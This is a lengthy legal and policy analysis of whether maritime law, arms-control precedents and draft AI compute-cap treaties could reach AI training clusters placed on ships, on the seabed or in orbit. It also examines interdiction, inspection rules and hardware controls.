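Article 110 of the law of the sea convention lists exceptions to the flag state's exclusive authority. A warship may board a foreign ship on the high seas if there are reasonable grounds to suspect that the ship is engaged in piracy, slave trading or unauthorized broadcasting, has no nationality, or is hiding that it has the warship's own nationality. Because government ships on non-commercial service are immune, a navy could not use these exceptions to board another country's military supply vessel carrying servers.

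An officer must check the ship's documents first and may examine the ship further only if suspicion remains. If the suspicion proves unfounded and the ship did nothing to justify it, the owner is entitled to compensation.

The right to board a ship does not by itself give a state the right to keep the cargo. Article 105 lets any state seize a pirate ship and the property on board, but the convention gives no similar power over a stateless ship. The United States holds that any country may apply its own laws to a stateless ship, while some other governments require a further connection between the ship and the country seizing it.

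Article 110 does not mention weapons. Ahlström (2005) argues in *The Proliferation Security Initiative* that states should not read its exceptions broadly, and that trafficking in weapons of mass destruction falls outside them. The case for including a cargo of servers is even weaker. However, the article also allows boarding when a treaty permits it, and governments have used treaties to widen their boarding rights.

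### The broadcasting exception

In the 1960s unlicensed radio stations broadcast pop music to Britain and its neighbors from ships anchored outside territorial waters. Article 109 lets several states prosecute such broadcasters, including any state where people can receive the signal or where it interferes with authorized radio traffic. Those states may arrest the people or the ship on the high seas and seize the broadcasting equipment without the flag state's consent.

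This is the closest the convention comes to what a compute cap would need, because a country affected by an offshore activity can act against its source. The article covers installations as well as ships. But it defines unauthorized broadcasting as radio or television programs intended for the general public that break international regulations. A cluster that sends a finished model to its owner by satellite or answers individual users' questions is not broadcasting. If the cluster also ran an unlicensed radio station, a state that received its broadcasts could seize the transmitter, but it would have a weak claim to the servers unless they produced the programs. The ship that delivered the servers would not be broadcasting.

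A new treaty could extend the idea by letting any country act if a model trained offshore might affect it. Since developers can send a model anywhere, nearly every navy would gain a right to board, and flag states would probably object. Offenders would also be harder to find than pirate radio stations, which anyone with a receiver could hear.

### One cargo released, one removed

On 9 December 2002 the Spanish frigate *Navarra* stopped the *So San*, a freighter carrying North Korean goods across the Arabian Sea. The ship was registered in Cambodia, but Spain boarded it as stateless because it was not flying a flag. Ahlström notes that accounts of this differ. Under sacks of cement, the boarding party found 15 short-range ballistic missiles with conventional warheads and 23 containers of nitric acid for rocket engines, none of which were listed on the ship's manifest.

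Spain handed the ship to the United States. Yemen protested that it had bought the missiles and wanted them delivered, and on 11 December the United States let the ship continue to Yemen with its cargo. A White House spokesman said that no rule of international law barred Yemen from accepting the missiles, and that there was "no clear authority to seize" them. North Korea called the boarding piracy. Dunne (2013), in *The Proliferation Security Initiative*, doubts that even the search was lawful, because an officer checking a ship's nationality has little reason to look in the hold.

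In October 2003 American and British officials suspected that the *BBC China* was carrying centrifuge parts for Libya's nuclear program. The ship flew the flag of Antigua and Barbuda, but a German company owned it. The German government asked the company to divert the ship to an Italian port, and the company agreed. Officials there found the parts, which were not listed on the manifest, and confiscated them.

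Both crews had hidden undeclared cargo. But officials seized the *BBC China*'s cargo in a port, where a foreign ship is subject to local law, so they did not need the flag state's authority. The buyers' positions also differed, because Libya had promised in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build nuclear weapons, whereas Yemen was free to buy the missiles.

Even in port, whether officials seize cargo may depend on whether the crew declared it. In 1999 Indian officials removed missile parts from a North Korean freighter, the *Ku Wol San*, because the crew had not declared them. India later said it would otherwise have let the parts through. AI servers are more like Yemen's missiles than Libya's centrifuges, because in most countries the buyer may lawfully own them.

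### Getting the flag state's consent

The *So San* affair embarrassed the US government, and in May 2003 President George W. Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative. Its participants promise to cooperate in interdiction, which means stopping, boarding and, where lawful, seizing a ship or its cargo. By June 2018, 105 countries and the Holy See had endorsed it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)*.

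The Proliferation Security Initiative's *Statement of Interdiction Principles* covers shipments of weapons of mass destruction, their delivery systems and related materials to or from states or groups "of proliferation concern". Participants commit to search suspect ships under their own flags, and to "seriously consider" letting others board those ships and seize such cargo. The commitment is political and creates no new legal powers. Dunne points out that if the *So San* sailed again, a navy would have to find its legal authority outside the Initiative.

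Drug enforcement provides a more useful model. Under Article 17 of the 1988 UN convention on drug trafficking (UNODC 1988), a party that suspects a foreign ship of carrying illegal drugs may ask the flag state to confirm the ship's registration, and then ask for permission to board and search it. If the search finds evidence, the flag state may also authorize action against the ship, the people on board and the cargo. The flag state must answer quickly, but the convention sets no deadline and does not treat silence as consent.

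The United States adapted this procedure for weapons in a series of two-country agreements, according to the US State Department. It signed the first with Liberia in February 2004 and had 11 by 2013. The partners include Panama and the Marshall Islands, which, like Liberia, have some of the world's largest ship registries. Under the Liberian and Panamanian agreements, a request that goes unanswered for two hours counts as approved, according to the Arms Control Association. The agreements cover the same weapons-related cargo as the Proliferation Security Initiative, and the flag state can still refuse.

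The *2005 Protocol to the Convention for the Suppression of Unlawful Acts* (2005), a wider agreement reached later in London, amended a treaty on maritime terrorism and made it a crime to knowingly ship biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Outside territorial waters, a party that suspects a ship flying another party's flag may ask that party for permission to search it. The flag state can agree, search the ship itself, join the search or refuse.

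A party to the protocol may also declare in advance that others can board its ships if it does not respond to a request within four hours. The four hours begin only when the flag state acknowledges the request, which it must do immediately. Alternatively, a party can give standing permission for all such searches. It can withdraw either declaration at any time. Dunne found in 2013 that several of the most active members of the Proliferation Security Initiative had not signed the protocol, and that some of those that had signed had not ratified it.

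If searchers find evidence, the flag state may let them hold the ship and cargo, but it alone can confiscate the cargo and prosecute the crew unless it gives up that right. Permission to board can therefore allow little more than boarding. Denmark declared in 2018 that its permission meant only that it would not complain of a breach of Danish sovereignty, according to the Dutch treaty database's page on the *Protocol of 2005 to the Convention for the Suppression of Unlawful Acts* (2005).

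The protocol has one provision that might cover AI hardware. It criminalizes shipping equipment, software or related technology that contributes significantly to the design, manufacture or delivery of a banned weapon, if the shipper intends that use. Servers meant for training a model to design a biological weapon could qualify. But a prosecutor would have to prove that intent, and a developer training a general-purpose model would have many other uses in mind, even if the model could also help with such a weapon.

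### Security Council resolutions

The Security Council can bind every UN member, including states that would never join a compute cap, but it has been cautious about authorizing states to board ships. Resolution 1540 of 2004 required all states to control exports of materials for weapons of mass destruction. However, *Limits on the Use of Force in Maritime Operations* notes that the resolution gave states no new authority to interdict ships under other flags.

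The Council went further on North Korea, beginning with sanctions in 2006. Resolution 1874 of 2009 called on states to inspect suspect ships on the high seas with the flag state's consent. A flag state that refuses must send the ship to a suitable port for inspection, and states must seize any banned goods that inspectors find. In December 2017 the Council banned the sale to North Korea of industrial machinery in two broad customs categories, one of which includes computers. The ban therefore probably already covers AI servers bound for North Korea, but only because of their destination.

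The resolutions on Libya made consent less important. In 2016 the Council authorized states to inspect ships off Libya that they reasonably suspected of carrying arms to or from the country. Inspecting states must make a good-faith effort to get the flag state's consent, but may go ahead without it and seize the arms. In practice, a flag state's objection can still stop a search. In November 2020 soldiers from a German frigate on a European Union mission boarded the Turkish freighter *Roseline A* after Turkey did not answer a request for consent. Turkey then objected, and the soldiers broke off the search.

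An earlier resolution on Libya is a better precedent for chips because it covered an ordinary commodity. In March 2014 the Security Council let states board ships that a UN committee had listed for illegally exporting Libyan crude oil, and direct them to return the oil. States were to seek the flag state's consent first. Like servers, crude oil is generally lawful to own, but the Council had identified particular ships and a government with a claim to the cargo.

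### Tankers under false flags

Recent boardings of oil tankers show how governments act when the cargo gives them no right to board. Sanctions that a country or the European Union imposes on its own do not override a foreign flag state's authority over its ships. But many tankers carrying sanctioned oil fly flags they have no right to use, which can make them stateless.

Estonia detained the tanker *Kiwala* in April 2025 for sailing without a valid flag. In September, French forces boarded the same ship, by then called *Boracay*, off France's Atlantic coast. Prosecutors investigated the crew for failing to prove the ship's nationality and for disobeying orders, not for carrying Russian oil. The tanker left with its cargo about a week later. In January 2026 the French navy boarded another tanker from Russia, the *Grinch*, in the Mediterranean, again on suspicion of a false flag.

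The United States has gone further and kept ships. In December 2025 it seized the *Skipper* off Venezuela under a warrant from an American court, and Guyana said the ship had been falsely flying the Guyanese flag. American forces also tried to stop the *Bella 1*, which fled across the Atlantic. During the chase, Russia registered the ship under a new name, *Marinera*. When American forces seized it in January 2026, the White House cited a court order and said the ship was stateless because it had flown a false flag. Russia replied that no state may use force against a ship properly registered in another country.

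Article 92 bars a ship from changing its flag during a voyage unless there is a real transfer of ownership or a change of registry. Russia could argue that it had changed the registry, and the United States could argue that a ship cannot escape a lawful pursuit by doing so. The American warrant does not settle the dispute, because it does not bind other countries. For a developer shipping chips, a valid registration would remove the ground that both France and the United States relied on.

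### A container of servers bound for a platform

Suppose a Liberian-flagged cargo ship is carrying 49 AI servers to a platform 300 nautical miles offshore. The servers weigh about six tonnes, fit in one shipping container and hold enough chips to break the proposed limit in a month. An American warship finds the cargo ship on the high seas. A coastal state may have authority over the platform, but that does not give the warship a right to board the cargo ship.

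| Legal ground | What it covers | Is the flag state's consent needed? | What states may seize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 110 | Ships without nationality | No | Disputed |
| Article 109 | Unauthorized public broadcasting | No | The ship and broadcasting equipment |
| 1988 drug convention | Illegal drugs | Yes | Ship and cargo, if the flag state agrees |
| US boarding agreements | Weapons of mass destruction, missiles and related materials | Yes, but two hours' silence can count | Ship and cargo, if the flag state agrees |
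| 2005 protocol | Weapons of mass destruction, and equipment intended for making them | Yes, unless given in advance | Ship and cargo, if the flag state agrees |
| North Korea resolutions | Banned trade with North Korea | Yes, on the high seas | Banned goods |
| Libya arms resolution | Arms going to or from Libya | No, but states must first seek it | Arms |

The ship has a genuine flag and carries no drugs or broadcasting equipment, so the warship cannot rely on the convention or the drug treaty. The United States could use its boarding agreement with Liberia only if it suspected weapons-related cargo. If it cited that suspicion merely to look for servers, it would risk a claim for compensation and might lose Liberia's cooperation. The 2005 protocol would require evidence that someone intended the servers for making a banned weapon. Servers are not arms, so the resolutions would apply only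 if the platform served North Korea.

The United States might claim self-defense. France used this argument to justify searching ships for arms bound for Algeria in the late 1950s and 1960s, and the flag states strongly criticized it. Israel used it to justify seizing the *Karine A*, which carried a large cargo of weapons, in January 2002. Even for weapons, the argument is controversial, because the UN Charter allows self-defense "if an armed attack occurs". A shipment of computers that might later train a dangerous model is much further from an attack.

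Asking Liberia or the shipowner for help would be more promising. Liberia can let another country board a Liberian ship for any reason, even without a treaty. To take the servers, though, officials would need a law that made the shipment illegal, and Liberia has no reason to pass one unless it joins the cap. The United States could also ask the shipowner to turn the ship back, as Germany did with the *BBC China*. This might work if the owner were based in a member state or feared losing business there.

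A search at sea would be difficult even with permission. The container might be at the bottom of a stack that the crew could not move without a crane. Under the 2005 protocol, states must consider whether they could act more safely at the next port, but this ship could unload at the platform first.

### What a new rule would need

A treaty for chips would have to define the banned cargo by its computing capacity and destination, because the shipper's intention would be too hard to prove. It could borrow from Article 16 of the drug convention, which requires the papers for lawful drug shipments to state the quantity and the names of the exporter and importer. If every large shipment of AI chips had to carry such papers, a navy could treat an undocumented shipment as suspect without knowing what anyone planned to train.

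The treaty would also need to make consent automatic after a few hours, instead of letting each member decide whether to accept this rule. It would have to let the boarding state take the container to port and hold it, so that the cargo was not released after a search, as happened with the *So San*. In return, members would probably demand compensation for mistakes. The objection that inspections could expose confidential information would be weaker here than in a data center, because new chips contain no customers' data or finished models.

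If Liberia stayed out of the treaty, the Security Council could still bind it with a resolution banning deliveries of AI hardware to undeclared offshore sites. The resolution could also authorize states to board ships after giving the flag state a short time to respond. The Libyan oil resolution suggests a narrower version, in which a committee would list particular ships. Either version would need the agreement of both Washington and Beijing, since each has a veto. Even then, many governments would have to change their own laws before they could seize the chips or punish the shipper, because a resolution binds states, not companies.

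### Stopping the chips in port

Most interdictions under the Proliferation Security Initiative take place in port, according to Dunne, who previously led counter-proliferation policy at the British customs authority. In port, customs officers can open a container under their own country's law, with cranes and specialists at hand. If the exporting country requires a license, they can also stop unlicensed chips without showing that anyone intends to break the cap. The United States has required licenses to export advanced AI chips to China since October 2022.

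Many license rules depend on the destination country, which is a problem when the destination is a platform outside any country. Governments could require a license for any delivery to the high seas. They could also copy the European Union's "catch-all" rule, which requires authorization to export any item that may be intended for weapons of mass destruction, even if it isn't on a control list. A version for computing would cover any chips that might be going to an undeclared cluster.

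Officials have less power over goods that are only passing through. When a container stays on board during a port call, many countries let customs seize it only for a breach of UN sanctions, and officers may have only a few hours to find it. In some countries the customs authority must pay the costs if it was wrong, which makes officers reluctant to act. A ship that passes through territorial waters without stopping is even harder to search. In 1989 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that ships have a right of innocent passage whatever their cargo.

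Servers are valuable for their weight, so sellers may also send them by air for most of the journey. No rule allows interdiction in international airspace, but a country can deny a suspect flight passage over its territory or require it to land for inspection.

Port controls work best while the chips are still in a country that enforces the cap. A developer could buy servers for a lawful data center on land, run them there for a year and then load them onto a ship in a non-member state. The original export license would have been valid, and customs officers at the last port would have no reason to stop the shipment. To prevent this, the exporting country would have to keep checking where the chips were after the sale.

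## Would the draft agreements on AI training reach facilities outside national territory?

The fullest draft of a cap on AI training would apply to many facilities outside national territory, but its inspection rules are written as if every site were inside a country. This leaves gaps for clusters on ships. Together, the rules would come close to banning clusters in orbit, although no article deals with satellites that carry AI chips.

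### Who must obey the limit

Article I of the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would commit each member to preventing the development of superintelligence "within their borders and jurisdictions". A state's jurisdiction extends beyond its borders to its ships, its registered satellites and most installations in its exclusive economic zone. A member would therefore have to prevent a forbidden training run on one of its barges even in international waters.

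Article IV, which contains the training limit, applies to developers wherever their chips are. Each member agrees not to let "any entity within its jurisdiction" conduct a run above the limit. If Singapore were a member and a company there rented a cluster on a Liberian ship for such a run, Singapore would have to stop the company even if Liberia had not joined. But a firm in a member state that only owned the ship or supplied its power could argue that its customer was conducting the run. The draft's ban on dangerous research also forbids funding, hosting or assisting the work. Scher and colleagues had in mind a company in one country that hires someone in a second country to operate chips in a third.

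The draft also deals with developers who split their hardware into small lots. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place or networked to work together, or if the links between machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total. Twenty-six satellites with 15 H100s each, connected by fast laser links, would therefore be a single covered cluster.

### A site that inspectors can reach

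Article V requires members to put every covered cluster in a declared facility that is open to physical inspection. It suggests, as an example, that inspectors should be able to reach any cluster from an international airport within 12 hours, but the agreement's technical body could choose another standard.

A ship travelling at 25 knots covers 300 nautical miles in 12 hours, so a cluster that far out would barely meet the 12-hour limit, and only if the airport were beside the dock. The voyage to the point in the South Pacific farthest from land, about 1,450 nautical miles out, would take 58 hours. The owner of a floating cluster could comply by towing it closer to shore. Compliance would be harder for a module on the seabed, because inspectors might reach the water above it in an hour and then wait days for a crane to lift it.

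Inspectors cannot reach the chips in a satellite. Article V also prohibits members from spreading their chips over so many locations that monitoring becomes infeasible, and SpaceX's planned constellation would have up to a million satellites. Each satellite would exceed the threshold for a covered cluster by itself.

Members must announce any transfer of AI chips 14 days ahead and wait for the technical body's approval. A launch would presumably count as a transfer, so the body could block it. Article V also forbids members to destroy AI chips without oversight, and broken chips count as working ones until someone certifies their destruction. Letting a dead satellite burn up in the atmosphere with its chips on board would break this rule unless the technical body accepted tracking data as proof.

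### Runs that need an inspector in the room

The draft allows training runs between its two thresholds only if American and Chinese inspectors approve each one in writing while "physically present at the training facility". Inspectors could live aboard a crewed barge, as fisheries observers do on some fishing vessels. They could not live aboard a facility in orbit, so every run above the lower threshold would be illegal there.

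The draft allows running finished models, but Article VII requires continuous on-site verification at every declared cluster. If the available methods cannot give enough assurance that the chips are doing only permitted work, the owner must switch them off, and someone must keep confirming that they are off. Even a satellite used only to run finished models for customers might therefore have to stay idle.

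This might change as the technology improves. Article VII's acceptable methods include monitoring devices on the chips and a means of disabling the chips remotely. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that devices able to resist a competent state would take two to five years to develop, with weaker versions possible in months. They knew of no significant progress in the year after that estimate appeared. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes such controls as feasible in principle but "unevenly mature in practice".

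### Inspecting a suspected site

Under Article X, any member may ask for a challenge inspection, but the agreement's Executive Council must approve it by consensus. The council would start with two members, the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own ships.

If the council approves an inspection, "the nation in which the site is present" must give access within 24 hours. Satellites and ships on the high seas are not in any nation. A willing flag state could still let inspectors aboard, but a reluctant one could argue that the article does not require it to. Similarly, a state that withdraws must remove its clusters from "its territory" or permanently disable them. It could claim that this does not apply to its satellites, although it would also have a general duty to cooperate.

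The table assumes that the ship's flag state or the satellite's state of registry has joined.

| Rule in the draft | Cluster on a ship 300 nautical miles out | Cluster on a satellite |
|---|---|---|
| No runs above the upper limit (Article IV) | Applies | Applies |
| Inspectors on site approve smaller runs (Article IV) | Possible if they can live aboard | Impossible |
| Declared site open to physical inspection (Article V) | Possible, with difficulty | Impossible |
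| Continuous on-site checks, or chips off (Article VII) | Possible with a crew | Chips stay off until remote checks are good enough |
| Access within 24 hours (Article X) | No state clearly owes it | No state clearly owes it |

### Other drafts

In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023) proposed the same upper limit in a much shorter text. Its main article commits each member to prohibit the civilian or military development, possession and use of AI systems above the limit, without specifying where the prohibition applies. A court could read that as covering the high seas and orbit, or only the places where a state normally has authority. Later articles of the treaty support the narrower reading because they refer to investigations "within their borders" and to developers under a member's "jurisdiction".

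The ban on possession and use is the most useful part of Miotti's draft against offshore training. A developer who trained a forbidden model at sea could not lawfully bring it ashore in a member state, and nobody there could lawfully use it. The training article in the draft by Scher and colleagues has no such rule. But Miotti's ban would also cover existing models above the limit, such as DeepSeek-R1, so it would outlaw much of the everyday computing companies want to do in orbit.

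Miotti's draft is much weaker on verification. Members would report their own hardware and negotiate in good faith about inspections and an international agency. The treaty would take effect 60 days after any two states ratified it, even if neither had a large data center.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a variant of the draft by Scher and colleagues, is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It uses the same territorial wording and 12-hour example. But under this version, the developer's government would report a medium-sized run to a new international agency, and the run would be approved if the agency did not respond within 30 days. No inspector would have to sign on site, so an orbital operator could at least apply. A majority of a 15-member council could order a challenge inspection, so the United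 States could not veto one alone. The drafters say they are "not well-versed in international law", and the gaps at sea and in orbit look more like oversights than choices.

A less ambitious proposal avoids the question of location. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest that AI companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power, have an independent auditor check the figures, and shift computing away from research on new capabilities. Because these duties apply to the company, they should also cover chips it rents in orbit, which an auditor could look for in its contracts and bills. The scheme would not detect a developer that did not keep honest records. Larsen and Dean regard it as a way to gain about a year for governments to set up something more durable.

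### Wording from older arms treaties

Arms treaties have handled places outside national territory better than these drafts do. Each party to the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 agreed to prohibit and prevent nuclear explosions "at any place under its jurisdiction or control" in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water, including the high seas. Jurisdiction is legal authority and control is actual power, so a state that ran a satellite from its own ground station would control it even if another state had registered it.

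The parties to the 1963 treaty also promised not to cause, encourage or take part in such explosions anywhere. A similar promise about training runs would cover the shipowner and the power supplier, which Article IV might miss. The treaty did not provide for inspections, and it left out underground tests because, as Scher and colleagues note, they were hard to detect.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 added a right to request a challenge inspection in another party's territory "or in any other place under the jurisdiction or control" of that party. Scher and colleagues quote this provision as the model for their own challenge inspections, but their own text omits the phrase that would have covered ships and satellites. Inspections under the convention are also harder to block, because they go ahead unless three-quarters of its executive council votes to stop them within 12 hours. No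 state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 goes furthest, because Article IV lets a party request an inspection in another party's territory, in any other place under that party's jurisdiction or control, "or in any area beyond the jurisdiction or control of any State". The last phrase would suit a case like the one in September 1979, when an American satellite detected a flash resembling a nuclear explosion over the southern ocean and no government took responsibility. At least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's Executive Council must approve an inspection.

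That phrase opens the water and the seabed to inspectors, but a ship there is still under its flag state's jurisdiction. For a compute cap, the phrase would therefore matter mainly for a module on the deep seabed that nobody admitted owning, or for a stateless barge. The words "jurisdiction or control" would be more useful because they would cover every ship and satellite belonging to a member. Governments have never used the 1996 treaty's inspection rules, because it has not entered into force. The United States and China have signed it but not ratified it.

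A compute cap could combine these provisions. It could ban large training runs anywhere under a member's jurisdiction or control, ban the member's citizens and companies from conducting them anywhere, and make the flag state or state of registry responsible for granting access. For a satellite, though, access could only mean data from instruments on board.

### States outside the agreement

None of this wording would bind a state that did not join. In May 2026 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a *Summary* explaining its researchers' draft. According to the *Summary*, Article I does not oblige members to enforce the ban on non-members, only to assist other members' reasonable measures or at least not impede them.

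The draft relies on controlling hardware. Article VI sets a presumption that members will refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking machines to non-member states or to "entities outside a Party State". That phrase is broad enough to cover a company on a platform that belongs to no country. Article VI would not stop a member's own company from moving its chips offshore. Only the transfer rule in Article V might prevent that.

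In a separate post, MIRI's researchers argue that an agreement can work without every country if its members control advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. This is persuasive for a non-member trying to build an AI industry from nothing, but less so for one that needs a few hundred chips for a ship. The 1963 test ban survived although France and China never joined it and continued testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. Their tests spread fallout but gave neither country anything the superpowers lacked.

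Non-members could also rent computing power. The draft lets them use chips in member states remotely because inspectors would be monitoring those chips, though Scher and colleagues mention a ban on such rentals as an option. A job that runs on several countries' satellites would be harder to monitor. *From Connectivity to Multi-Orbit Intelligence* proposes scheduling software that follows legal limits, such as a list of permitted operators, and keeps a tamper-evident log of where data has gone. Members could use these logs to trace a training run split across satellites back to one customer, but an operator outside the agreement would have no reason to keep them.

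### The use of force

Article XII states that the development of superintelligence "anywhere on earth" would threaten all members. Taken literally, that phrase excludes orbit, but the paragraph authorizing action has no geographic limit. A member may take "Protective Actions" if there is credible evidence that any state or other actor is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the agreement. These actions include cyber sabotage, seizure of a cluster and military strikes. Except in emergencies, the member must first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council.

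The draft's definitions broaden this power. Under Article II, any unauthorized AI development that breaks the training limits "shall be assumed" to aim at superintelligence, so even a run slightly above the limit would qualify. Since outsiders struggle to tell training from inference, a member might attack a barge that was only running trained models for customers. The member would have to explain its action publicly, and the Executive Council would review it. But the council decides by consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

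Members agree in advance not to treat a justified Protective Action as aggression, but they cannot bind non-members. Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, a state's duties under the Charter, including the ban on using force, prevail over its duties under any other treaty. A non-member could therefore regard the sinking of its barge as an unlawful attack. Scher and colleagues list precedents such as the Stuxnet computer attack on Iran's centrifuges and the Israeli and American airstrikes of June 2025. These show that states take such action, but do not establish that they have a right to.

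At sea, a navy could use limited force, such as cutting a power cable or boarding the barge and removing the servers without hurting the crew. The effects of a missile strike in orbit would be much harder to contain. In 2007 China destroyed one of its own weather satellites about 865 kilometers up, within the range of altitudes planned for SpaceX's data centers. The strike created more than 3,000 trackable fragments, many of them still in orbit years later. The draft directs members to minimize harm to civilians and essential services "wherever practical" but does not mention debris, which could hit any country's satellites, including the attacker's.

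Methods that don't destroy the satellite also have limits. Jamming its radio would not interrupt a training run that needs no contact with the ground, and narrow laser links are hard to jam. Another spacecraft could grab the satellite and tow it out of its orbit, as a Chinese one did in 2022 with a dead navigation satellite, but a working satellite might maneuver to avoid capture. Hacking the satellite or raiding its control center would create no debris, and if the operators were in a member state, the police could order them to stop.

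### Checks before launch or sailing

Governments would have less need for force if they controlled the hardware before launch. At the launch site, inspectors could count the chips, record their serial numbers and install devices that limited or logged what the chips did. Because not even the owner can visit a satellite after launch, a seal or limiter that an engineer could remove from a server on land would probably stay in place for the whole mission.

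The device would have to restrict the links between the chips inside each satellite, or count the chips' operations and stop them at the limit. Slowing only the links between satellites would not be enough, because a single satellite might be able to reach the limit. Scher and colleagues describe another option, a hardware lock that disables the chips unless several governments keep renewing their approval. The renewals could be sent to the satellite by radio, and members that suspected a forbidden run could let the approval lapse instead of firing a missile at the satellite.

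This is the most promising way to allow AI chips in orbit under a strict cap, but it has serious weaknesses. Engineers could not repair a faulty lock after launch, and a hacker who defeated one might defeat thousands of identical ones. The politics may be even harder, because the United States and China would each have to let the other help decide whether its satellites kept working.

An inspection before sailing would be worth less, because a ship's crew could break the seals at sea or take on more chips from another vessel. The members would need cameras or inspectors on board, much as the American nuclear regulator stations two resident inspectors at each commercial power plant. An uncrewed module on the seabed is an intermediate case. Its owner would need a ship to raise and open it, and a good seal would show afterward that someone had opened it.

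### Following chips from the factory

Checks in port or at a launch site miss chips that never pass through a member state's ports or launch sites. Under Article VI, monitoring would therefore run from the factory until each chip was in a declared cluster. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because so few companies are involved. Nvidia designs most AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and most AI chips come from two or three plants. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. The main exception is China, which has its own chip industry, so its membership would matter here too.

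Tracking new chips does not account for those already sold. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even 100,000 would be enough for about 250 clusters that could each reach the limit in a month. The problem should shrink with time, since AI chips typically last only a few years.

The draft also lets anyone keep up to 16 H100s without declaring them, so a buyer could gather 25 lots of that size and load 400 chips onto a ship. The chips would cost about $12.5 million at 2025 prices. Members promise only "reasonable efforts" to notice when someone is collecting chips this way.

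A chip that could prove its location would be harder to move secretly from its declared site. A trusted server would send the chip a coded question and time its signed reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within two milliseconds would prove that the chip was no more than 300 kilometers away. Updated firmware (the built-in software that controls a chip) could add this check to existing chips, although owners could refuse the update, and Scher and colleagues doubt that the check would defeat a determined state. A chip on a ship with a slow satellite link could not prove where it was, but it would fail to reply within the time expected from its declared site, so inspectors would know to look for it.
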